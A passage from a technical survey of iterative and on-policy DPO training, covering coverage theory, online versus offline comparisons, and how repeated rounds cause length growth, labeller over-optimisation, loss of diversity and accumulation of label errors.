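$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$$

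Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights. The reference model has all weights at zero, and the best policy has weights $\theta^*$ within distance $R$ of zero. The proof assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, that some choice of weights gives the best policy, and that this policy's responses vary in every feature. Each round must also minimise the DPO loss exactly and keep the original reference model.

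Coverage in this setting depends on how much the features vary. If the best policy's answers vary in politeness but the current policy's do not, pairs from the current policy provide little information about how much politeness matters. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. It equals 1 when $r$ is zero and is at most $e^{2r}$.

If the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the best one and supplies $n$ labelled pairs, the next policy is, with high probability, within a distance $r_{k+1}$ given by

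$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the number of features, the scale of the rewards and some logarithms. A closer policy has better coverage, so the next $n$ pairs locate the best policy more precisely. In the invented case below, $R = 3$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and $n = 403A$. The last column applies the same formula to an equal total number of pairs sampled only from the initial policy.

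| Batches of labels | Distance, new pairs each round | Coverage coefficient for the next batch | Distance, all pairs from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.50 |

The first batch is equally useful to the offline and on-policy learners, but the offline learner would need about 360 batches to match the fourth on-policy round. Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only $n$ pairs from the initial policy can bring the squared error below a constant times $C(R)/n$.

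To reach a distance of ε, offline DPO therefore needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, while on-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The offline learner pays for poor coverage and for precision multiplied together. The on-policy learner pays for poor coverage mainly at the start and for precision at the end. With enough pairs per round, its distance shrinks by a constant factor each time until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

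Both methods need a first batch of at least about $C(R)$ pairs. If the starting policy almost never writes a good answer, sampling from it again does not get learning started. These rates also assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, because the number of labels needed grows exponentially with that range.

The theorem leaves out much of what goes wrong in a language model. It assumes a policy with few weights and varied data, so the loss has a single minimum and training cannot shift probability to arbitrary unseen text. It also assumes that every new label comes from the true preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that with a flawed judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The result therefore supports collecting new labels from a reliable judge, but it does not explain why online training should help when the judge is a reward model trained on the original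 dataset.

The analysis also suggests how to divide a labelling budget between rounds. Under a slightly stronger assumption about $C(r)$, large batches are most useful in the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when precision matters. A second method samples half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature. It needs only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. The method is hard to apply to language models because designing the distribution means solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, but the result shows that well-chosen off-policy responses can replace several rounds of sampling.

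### How sampling quality changes the gradient

DPO's gradient can use only the responses it receives. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a single training step when an update to one response leaves the others unchanged. The change in a response's implicit reward is roughly proportional to

$$q(y)\,\big[P(y) - P_\theta(y)\big]$$

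where $q(y)$ is how often the response appears in the data, $P(y)$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and $P_\theta(y)$ is the share that the policy's implicit rewards predict. If a response wins 80% of the time and the policy predicts 50%, training raises its probability until the prediction reaches 80%. If the response never appears, $q(y)$ is zero and nothing changes.

New samples raise $q(y)$ for the responses the policy currently writes, which are the ones users will see.

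The same team studied picking the best of $K$ samples in a toy model, where each answer is a single number and the reward falls with its squared distance from a target. Each pair contains the best of $K$ samples and one ordinary sample. When the policy's average answer is three standard deviations from the target and $K$ is very large, the loss curves about five times as sharply around the policy's current position as it does with two ordinary samples, which makes the target easier to locate. When the average answer is on target, the curvature is at most three quarters of the ordinary value, so selection helps most while the policy is poor.

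In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model, replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, with samples drawn from that policy, the new policy won 58.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO but only 52.1% against the first-round policy. The two-round policy also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of its lead.

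### Controlled comparisons of online and offline training

A clean test would change only the source of the responses and keep the prompts, the labeller, the number of labels and the amount of compute the same. Each published comparison fails to keep at least one of these the same.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies offline and online on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both kinds of run used the IPO loss and drew prompts from the same collections. The offline runs used the recorded comparisons. The online runs sampled pairs from the current policy, and a preference model that the team had trained on those comparisons labelled them. The online policies therefore received many more machine labels but no additional human ones. A separate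 "golden" preference model judged the results.

The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model and did not match computing cost. Online training generally gave better answers at the same divergence and reached a higher peak quality on all four datasets, with the largest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results pooled many settings while the online runs used one, so tuning probably did not cause the gap.

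Training over-optimised both with and without fresh comparisons. In both cases, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, though they were higher with fresh comparisons.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes a tighter comparison using the DPO loss and Reddit summaries. All the runs use the same fine-tuned Pythia model, human comparisons and training settings. For the online runs, the team trained a reward model on the human comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They did this once, so "online" here means a single round of iterative training. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

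| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on new pairs from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new pairs from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, one stage on new pairs beat one stage on recorded pairs by about 6 points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, adding a stage on new pairs beat a second epoch on the recorded pairs by 7 points. For the larger model, running offline DPO before training on new pairs did not help.

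The human labels, prompts and training steps match, but the online runs also generated and scored 25 summaries per prompt. Choosing the best and worst of 25 probably produced better preferred responses and clearer contrasts than the recorded pairs. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from this selection rather than from using the policy's own responses.

According to Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) also found that methods with on-policy sampling generally do better in practice. The 2025 paper's own results complicate that conclusion.

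Kim, Yun and colleagues repeated the summarisation comparison with a 1.4B Pythia model and a larger reward model. Their on-policy runs sampled and labelled a new pair for every prompt in each of five rounds. The offline runs trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy results kept improving, while the offline results levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

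This design uses the same prompts and labeller for the offline and on-policy runs, and both start with pairs sampled from the model being trained. But the on-policy runs receive five times as many labels. The result shows that new pairs are better than repeated ones, as one would expect of any method prone to memorisation. Sampling five pairs per prompt from the initial model would have shown whether drawing later pairs from later policies matters.

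In a second experiment, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the labeller. Over three on-policy rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. Offline training reached 41.3% after three epochs. It did better than on-policy training on some other tests, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 57.2% and on-policy training scored 55.5%.

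The team also tried giving the margin a finite target by training on the win probability implied by the reward model's scores, instead of only on which answer won. This gave a length-corrected win rate of 44.0% with on-policy pairs, slightly below ordinary DPO, and 36.5% with offline pairs, well below it.

### When off-policy pairs work better

Sun and colleagues used the same labeller, as well as the same prompts, for existing and fresh comparisons. They had a preference model called PairRM relabel UltraFeedback's response pairs and label the policy's own responses to the same prompts. They trained three models for two rounds, with every combination of the two kinds of data. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

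| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

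Llama did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from UltraFeedback's responses in the first round, then gained 12.5 points from its own in the second. It finished 14 points lower when both rounds used its own responses. Phi-2 did slightly worse with its own responses in every matched pair of runs. Those differences are under 2 points, close to the sampling error, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with off-policy data.

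Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, a weak policy needs diverse responses to learn what the labeller prefers. In the second, a stronger policy needs high-quality responses to refine what it already does. To choose the data, they have the labeller compare the policy's responses with off-policy responses to the same prompts, and they recommend training on the policy's responses if those win more often. Before training, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the rule correctly predicted the better data for all three. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The policy's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but the off-policy data gave the larger gain.

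The test is easy to run and means using whichever source writes better responses. That fits the coverage theory, in which a policy far from the best one produces uninformative pairs. It also explains how the same procedure can help one model and hurt another.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred response matters most, whoever wrote it. They used a reward model to sort responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels, then trained an 8B Llama model on different pairings. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low quality to the best raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when the preferred response was always the best one and the quality of the rejected response changed. In another test that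 kept the preferred responses the same, widening the quality gap by choosing worse rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues also examine a form of online DPO that keeps the preferred responses fixed and samples each rejected response from the current policy. When β is small, margins stay near zero and every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The average push on the rejected responses is then proportional to

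$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The pushes cancel because probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a small KL penalty. The team's experimental results are fairly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further supervised fine-tuning. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

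The proof applies to methods such as SPIN, whose preferred responses come from a fixed dataset, at least while margins remain small. It does not cover the usual iterative procedure, in which the label source rejects a response because it is worse than another sample. The pushes then no longer cancel, and the preferred responses can improve from one round to the next.

On-policy data still helped in Pan and colleagues' tests. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Doubling the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. This suggests a small amount of on-policy data can provide much of the benefit, provided the rest of the dataset is good.

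Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also found that the better source of responses depends on the dataset. They compared DPO with three related methods, training 225 models with each, using either the dataset's responses or new ones sampled from the initial model. On Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model than the ones they trained, most methods did best with the dataset's responses. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the initial models' own, most methods did best with newly sampled ones.

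In Matrenok and colleagues' tests of their own method, QRPO, the better source of responses also depended on β. At β = 0.1 the model's own samples gave higher rewards, while at β = 0.003 the stronger model's responses gave the highest rewards of all. A higher β keeps the policy close to what it already writes, so comparisons of its own answers are the most relevant, while a lower β lets it move far enough to imitate the stronger model. Matrenok and colleagues caution that the low-β approach may be unstable in large training pipelines, and they did not measure this trade-off for DPO.

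Collecting new samples can also be expensive. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. In a trial of online reinforcement learning, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. For the final agent, they instead sampled attempts once from their fine-tuned model, made about 21,000 preference pairs and ran one stage of DPO. Scores rose on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

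The finished agent beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. The two agents also differ in their data and earlier training, so the result does not isolate the effect of online sampling. It shows that one batch of pairs from the starting policy can be useful when each new batch would take a lot of resources to collect.

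### Rival explanations for the online advantage

The results from Tang and colleagues and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are puzzling because their online runs used no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF, despite its separate reward model, arrives at the same policies as DPO if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The online runs' advantage must therefore come from some way real training departs from those conditions.

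The paper's explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a network can learn a simple rule for judging from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn how to write. Online training searches only for policies that are optimal under such simple rules, while offline DPO has to search all policies. In support, the team found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better.

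If this explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this in two ways. When the model wrote two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online stage raised this only to 23.2%. In the other test, the label source favoured summaries that shared more words, in order, with a hidden human-written summary. A judge that can't see that summary has to guess its wording. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on this measure, and 0.352 after the online stage.

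Both results fit the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave far fewer unseen responses that could gain probability, so new samples should also bring little benefit if their value comes from coverage. In the hidden-summary test, the offline pairs already came from the model being trained, which removes much of the usual difference between offline and fresh data. A reward model that lacks access to the hidden summary is also likely to judge responses poorly, and poor judgments should help less under any explanation.

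If coverage or the missing KL penalty is the main cause, offline training should improve when its data come from a policy close to the one being trained, and Tang and colleagues found that it does. Adding a KL penalty estimated from new, unlabelled samples should also close part of the gap, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments with HyPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports evidence that weaker regularisation does not fully explain the gap.

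If only the quality of the preferred responses matters, responses from a stronger model should work at least as well as the policy's own. Sun and colleagues tested this directly by training Zephyr, after its first round on UltraFeedback, either on responses from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct or on its own, with the same prompts and labeller. The length-corrected win rate reached 29.3% with Llama's responses and 33.3% with Zephyr's. Without the correction, both were about 37%. Quality therefore explains much of the gain, and any further benefit from on-policy sampling depends on whether the win rate is corrected for length.

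It is also unclear whether reward models judge responses better than DPO policies do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that reward models generalise better to held-out comparisons and unfamiliar responses. But Chen, Liu and colleagues found that, on their policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than an ordinary reward model did. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies classified pairs better than online policies but wrote worse answers, and that classification accuracy had little relation to answer quality. A policy can rank two given responses correctly and still put most of its probability on a third, so better judgement alone would not close the gap.

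To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a single labeller, equal numbers of pairs from the initial policy, the current policy and a stronger model, and preferred responses of similar quality in each set. If the current policy's pairs still gave the best results, neither extra labels nor better preferred responses could be the reason.

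## How repeated rounds go wrong

New responses keep the comparisons close to the current policy, but they don't correct errors in the source of the labels. If the same reward model or judge labels every round, each round gives the policy another chance to find responses that the labeller scores too highly. The labeller's score then almost always keeps rising, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes of fixed reward models, while true quality often begins to fall. Iteration can therefore replace overfitting to a dataset with over-optimisation of the labeller's score.

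### One error carried through the loop

Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 100 tokens longer, a judge picks the longer one 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this bias is a reward advantage of 0.1, or 0.001 per token, which nobody would notice by checking individual labels.

The starting policy's answers average 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. Longer answers win slightly more often than they should, so the pairs inherit the bias and DPO makes longer answers more likely. If lengths follow a normal distribution, β is 0.1 and training reaches the optimum, the average length rises by

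$$\frac{\text{bias per token} \times \text{variance}}{\beta} = \frac{0.001 \times 10{,}000}{0.1} = 100 \text{ tokens}$$

The next samples average 400 tokens, and the judge still favours the longer of two answers. If each round replaces the reference model with the latest policy, the average rises to 500 and then 600, although the judge's bias has not changed. With a fixed reference model, the optimum would stay at 400.

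The judge's average score rises by 0.1 in every round, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement. A real judge's bias towards length probably weakens at some point, and real training stops short of the optimum, but the drift is in the same direction.

### Length growth in practice

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7B chat model for three rounds, using a 34B reward model to provide the labels. They did one run without a length penalty and another with Park and colleagues' penalty, set at 0.02 per token from the second round. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.

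| Model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1, before any penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, answers became four times as long as the starting model's, and the raw win rate was 12 points higher than the length-corrected one. Results on other tests got worse. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, a single stage of offline DPO scored 22.1%, and three rounds without the penalty scored 18.1%. The run with the penalty scored 20.7%, so controlling length recovered only part of the loss.

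The penalty did not prevent a decline in mathematics either. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Meanwhile, the reward model's average score for each round's responses rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and −4.31.

Some of the growth in response length comes from switching to the policy's own responses, before any repeated rounds. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B Mistral model on UltraFeedback prompts with PairRM as the labeller. Replacing the dataset's responses with the model's own raised the average answer length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The raw win rate rose by 8.8 points, but the length-corrected rate rose by only 2.9. Training in rounds then raised scores further and made the length problem worse, though the problem was generally milder with stronger starting models.

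Their own loss reduces the weight on a pair when the reference model finds the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. Since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, this acts partly as a length penalty. In their tests, models trained with this loss gave shorter answers than models trained with ordinary iterative DPO, at similar scores.

### Why the pairs become alike

Two responses from one policy usually share a format and a style, and often most of their content. Shen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.86 between the preferred and rejected responses that their model had written, compared with 0.64 for those in UltraFeedback. Under the same model, the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses differed by less than 3 for the model's own pairs and by about 100 for UltraFeedback's.

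Preferred and rejected responses can become more similar from round to round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds in which it judged its own answers. The quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold, and their internal representations grew more similar.

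For the difference between DPO's pushes on the two responses, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \le C\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the two representations. As they converge, the pushes cancel and learning stalls, provided that $C$, which depends on the pair, stays bounded. Shen and colleagues suspect nearly the opposite problem, that forcing apart two similar and likely responses makes the updates too large.

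Whichever account is right, the labels become less reliable. Under Bradley-Terry, a quality gap of 1.8 gives the better response an 86% chance of winning. If the gap shrinks ninefold to 0.2, the chance falls to 55%. A length bias worth 0.1 is about 6% of the original gap but half of the new one, so a constant bias has more influence over the labels as the policy improves. Pairs of similar responses also increase the risk of likelihood displacement.

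Wang and colleagues' main remedy is to take the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of rejected responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Initial or current model, whichever scores lower | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

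The benefit grows over the first three rounds, as one would expect if the preferred and rejected responses were becoming more alike. In the full method, a temporary model trained one step ahead also supplies better preferred responses. The full method reached 27.9% in two rounds, each with two training runs.

### Loss of diversity

Training on accurate labels can still narrow the range of what a policy writes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty greatly over-represents majority preferences. If people are almost indifferent between two synonyms, the policy may still use one nearly all the time.

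Repeated rounds strengthen this effect when the reference model is updated each round. Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two wordings, the policy starts by using both equally often, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the policy uses the preferred wording 60% of the time after one round, 77% after three and 98% after ten.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse the long-run behaviour of iterative IPO. Let α be how closely the reference model follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one replaced every round. Let $w_t(y)$ be a response's win rate against the responses sampled in round $t$. Apart from a constant,

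$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha \log \pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{w_t(y)}{\tau}$$

If preferences follow a consistent ranking and are stronger between responses further apart in it, then with α = 1 all the probability eventually goes to the top response. If α is below 1, other responses keep some probability. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ shows that the policy settles where it would with a fixed reference and τ multiplied by $1-\alpha$. A reference that follows the policy with weight α = 0.9 therefore ends up restraining it only as much as a fixed reference with a tenth of the penalty.

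Cyclic preferences can cause a different failure, in which the policy oscillates instead of settling. In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one, τ is 0.1 and all samples come from the current policy. A policy that starts by giving the responses nearly equal probability settles if the reference is fixed, but at α = 0.3 it keeps oscillating, favouring each response in turn. At α = 1 it oscillates whatever the value of τ. When α is below 1, a larger τ, a reference that moves less or some off-policy samples can restore stability.

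The team's experiments used small simulated policies choosing among four responses, with preferences built from human ratings. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences contained cycles, even though picking a random quality, such as helpfulness, for each comparison made cycles more likely. The simulations support the theory's account of the loop, but they don't measure how fast a language model would lose variety.

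Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models trained to reason at length with models trained to answer directly. Much of the loss occurred before DPO, when supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the reasoning models and 38% in the direct-answer models. A single DPO stage then removed more from the direct-answer models, but slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

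Diversity across prompts and repetition within an answer can change separately. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applies up to six rounds of DPO to a model that reconstructs text from another model's internal activity. The trained model's outputs for different inputs stayed distinct, but individual outputs became more repetitive. A developer who only compared outputs with one another would have missed the repetition.

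### Errors passed on through the reference model

When the reference model is updated each round, everything the last round taught, including its mistakes, becomes the new starting point. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tracked single traits through this process. In one experiment, they used DPO to make Qwen3-4B-Instruct superstitiously optimistic. In each later round, the latest model wrote the preferred responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones, which imitates users who always favour the newest model.

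When each round continued from the previous round's model, the trait usually grew stronger or held steady, and in some runs it became extreme. A mystical, effusive tone also grew stronger. Most of the superstitious models stayed coherent, and their range of possible continuations widened at first, so a bias can spread without an early loss of variety. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, even though the latest model still supplied the preferred responses. Restarting resets both the policy and the reference model, so the experiment can't show which one carried the trait between rounds.

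*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) studied the effect of wrong labels. Fu and Xue ran three rounds on a 3B Llama model, with a reward model as the labeller, and flipped a share of the labels at random. Ordinary iterative DPO used the previous policy as the reference. Their alternative, model merging, used an average of the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model.

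| Share of labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The win rate kept rising with clean labels, but when 10% of the labels were flipped, it fell by 1.8 points in the third round. That is close to the sampling error for 1,000 prompts, but the fall was 6.3 points on prompts from another dataset, so it is probably real. The policy's score from the reward model that supplied the labels also fell. That score should have risen if the policy had been exploiting the reward model, so the fall has a different cause from the length growth above.

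Fu and Xue blame errors that accumulate in the reference model, but their table only partly supports this. When half the labels were wrong, they carried no information, and three rounds of training on them barely changed the win rate. The win rate fell steadily when 70% were wrong and the labels favoured the worse response on average, so consistent errors seem to accumulate much more than random ones.

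Merging also gained 6.9 points with clean labels, compared with 8.7 points when 10% of labels were flipped, so most of its benefit has little to do with label noise. An averaged reference is closer to the starting model than the latest policy is, and this extra restraint may explain the benefit. A plain average of the policies, without learned weights, reached 63.7% at 10% noise.

### When the policy judges itself

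In self-rewarding training, the policy learns about quality only through its own judgement. Once it cannot detect differences between its answers, it produces ties or arbitrary labels, and further rounds mostly train it on its own biases. Training on pairs of answers improves its writing directly but its judging only as a side effect. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's agreement with human rankings rose by just 3 points over two rounds of DPO.

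In self-rewarding, the model writes answers and judges them. Meta-Rewarding also has it judge its own judgements, so training can improve its judging as well as its answers. In results listed by Shen and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta-Rewarding had a length-corrected win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.9% for ordinary self-rewarding, with answers of similar length. On Arena-Hard the gap was only 0.9 points. The same network fills all three roles, so a model that mistakes length for quality when judging answers may also approve of judgements that reward length.

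An outside judge has different blind spots from the model being trained, but it also needs to judge well. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with a separate 6B judge, results were about the same, while a 13B judge clearly improved them. For a 7B Mistral model, Shen and colleagues reported a length-corrected win rate of 21.0% with the model's own labels, 20.5% with labels from a larger general-purpose language model and 23.9% with labels from PairRM.

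### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, from January 2026, proves that a self-rewarding loop can be stable. Its reward is the policy's own log-probability for a response, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, not a grade written in words. The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithms, after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, that share is at most

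$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the initial policy's probability for its top answer, so it is large when the initial policy gives its top answers low probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero in every round, that the network can represent the best policy, and that β is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

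The paper concludes that the influence of a poor initial policy fades exponentially, because the second term shrinks with every round. But $c$ also covers the initial policy, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the second term is never larger than the first. Even unlimited rounds can therefore at best halve the one-round bound. An unsure initial policy still weakens the guarantee through $c$.

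The bound is also loose for long answers. If the top answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, its probability is about 0.00003. Ignoring constants and taking $\gamma\delta = 1$, the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds about 37,000.

The small β is a large part of why repeated rounds go wrong. For 10,000 pairs it is about 0.01, so if a policy assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, a single exact update moves it almost entirely to the first.

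The theorem holds whether or not the favoured answer is good. If the 60% answer is wrong, the policy becomes confidently wrong. The theorem does not cover judges that grade in words, Meta-Rewarding, biased reward models or answers that grow longer. It also does not protect diversity, because it guarantees that nearly all the probability ends up on one answer, which Chen, He and colleagues call collapse.

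### Refreshing the label source

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, used in place of people, provided new labels for 1,000 instructions. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They used proximal policy optimisation rather than DPO, so the results are more relevant to the source of the labels than to DPO's loss.

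In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model each round still had positive gold scores at similar divergences. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

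Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the newest 1,000 instructions still clearly beat the first round. Since the amount of data was the same, that improvement must come from labelling more recent responses. Keeping the older labels adds the benefit of a larger dataset.

Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest reward model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as training on all the data by the fourth round.

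The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, though it gives up the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover after over-optimising in the second, even with a better reward model, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the last policy and its own starting point gave steady gains but did not fix the worst runs.

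Labels can also come from outside the loop. *DRIFT* (2025) takes rejected responses from real conversations in which users showed dissatisfaction, and samples the preferred ones from the current policy. This keeps a contrast within each pair, although no user has approved the preferred response.

A label source that checks solutions against recorded answers can still label lucky guesses as good solutions. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, as a model improved over the rounds, drawing 16 samples per problem produced more solutions that had a correct answer but invented reasoning. If a model cannot solve a problem but guesses the answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one lucky guess is about 10% with two samples and 56% with 16. The paper's alternative refines and filters solutions instead of drawing so many samples, and it moved the policy less than half as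 far from the reference model.

### Choosing the last round

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* keeps the round with the best validation performance rather than the last one, because the gains shrank and repetition grew over successive rounds. The same rule suits chat models if the judge that picks the round did not also supply the preference labels, since a shared bias would make the most biased round look best. The final result should also come from a different benchmark than the one used to pick the round. Shen and colleagues picked the round with the highest Arena-Hard score and then reported that score, which is probably slightly too high as a result.

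One held-out measure may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' penalised run, the third round scored best on AlpacaEval 2, but the first scored best on GSM8K.
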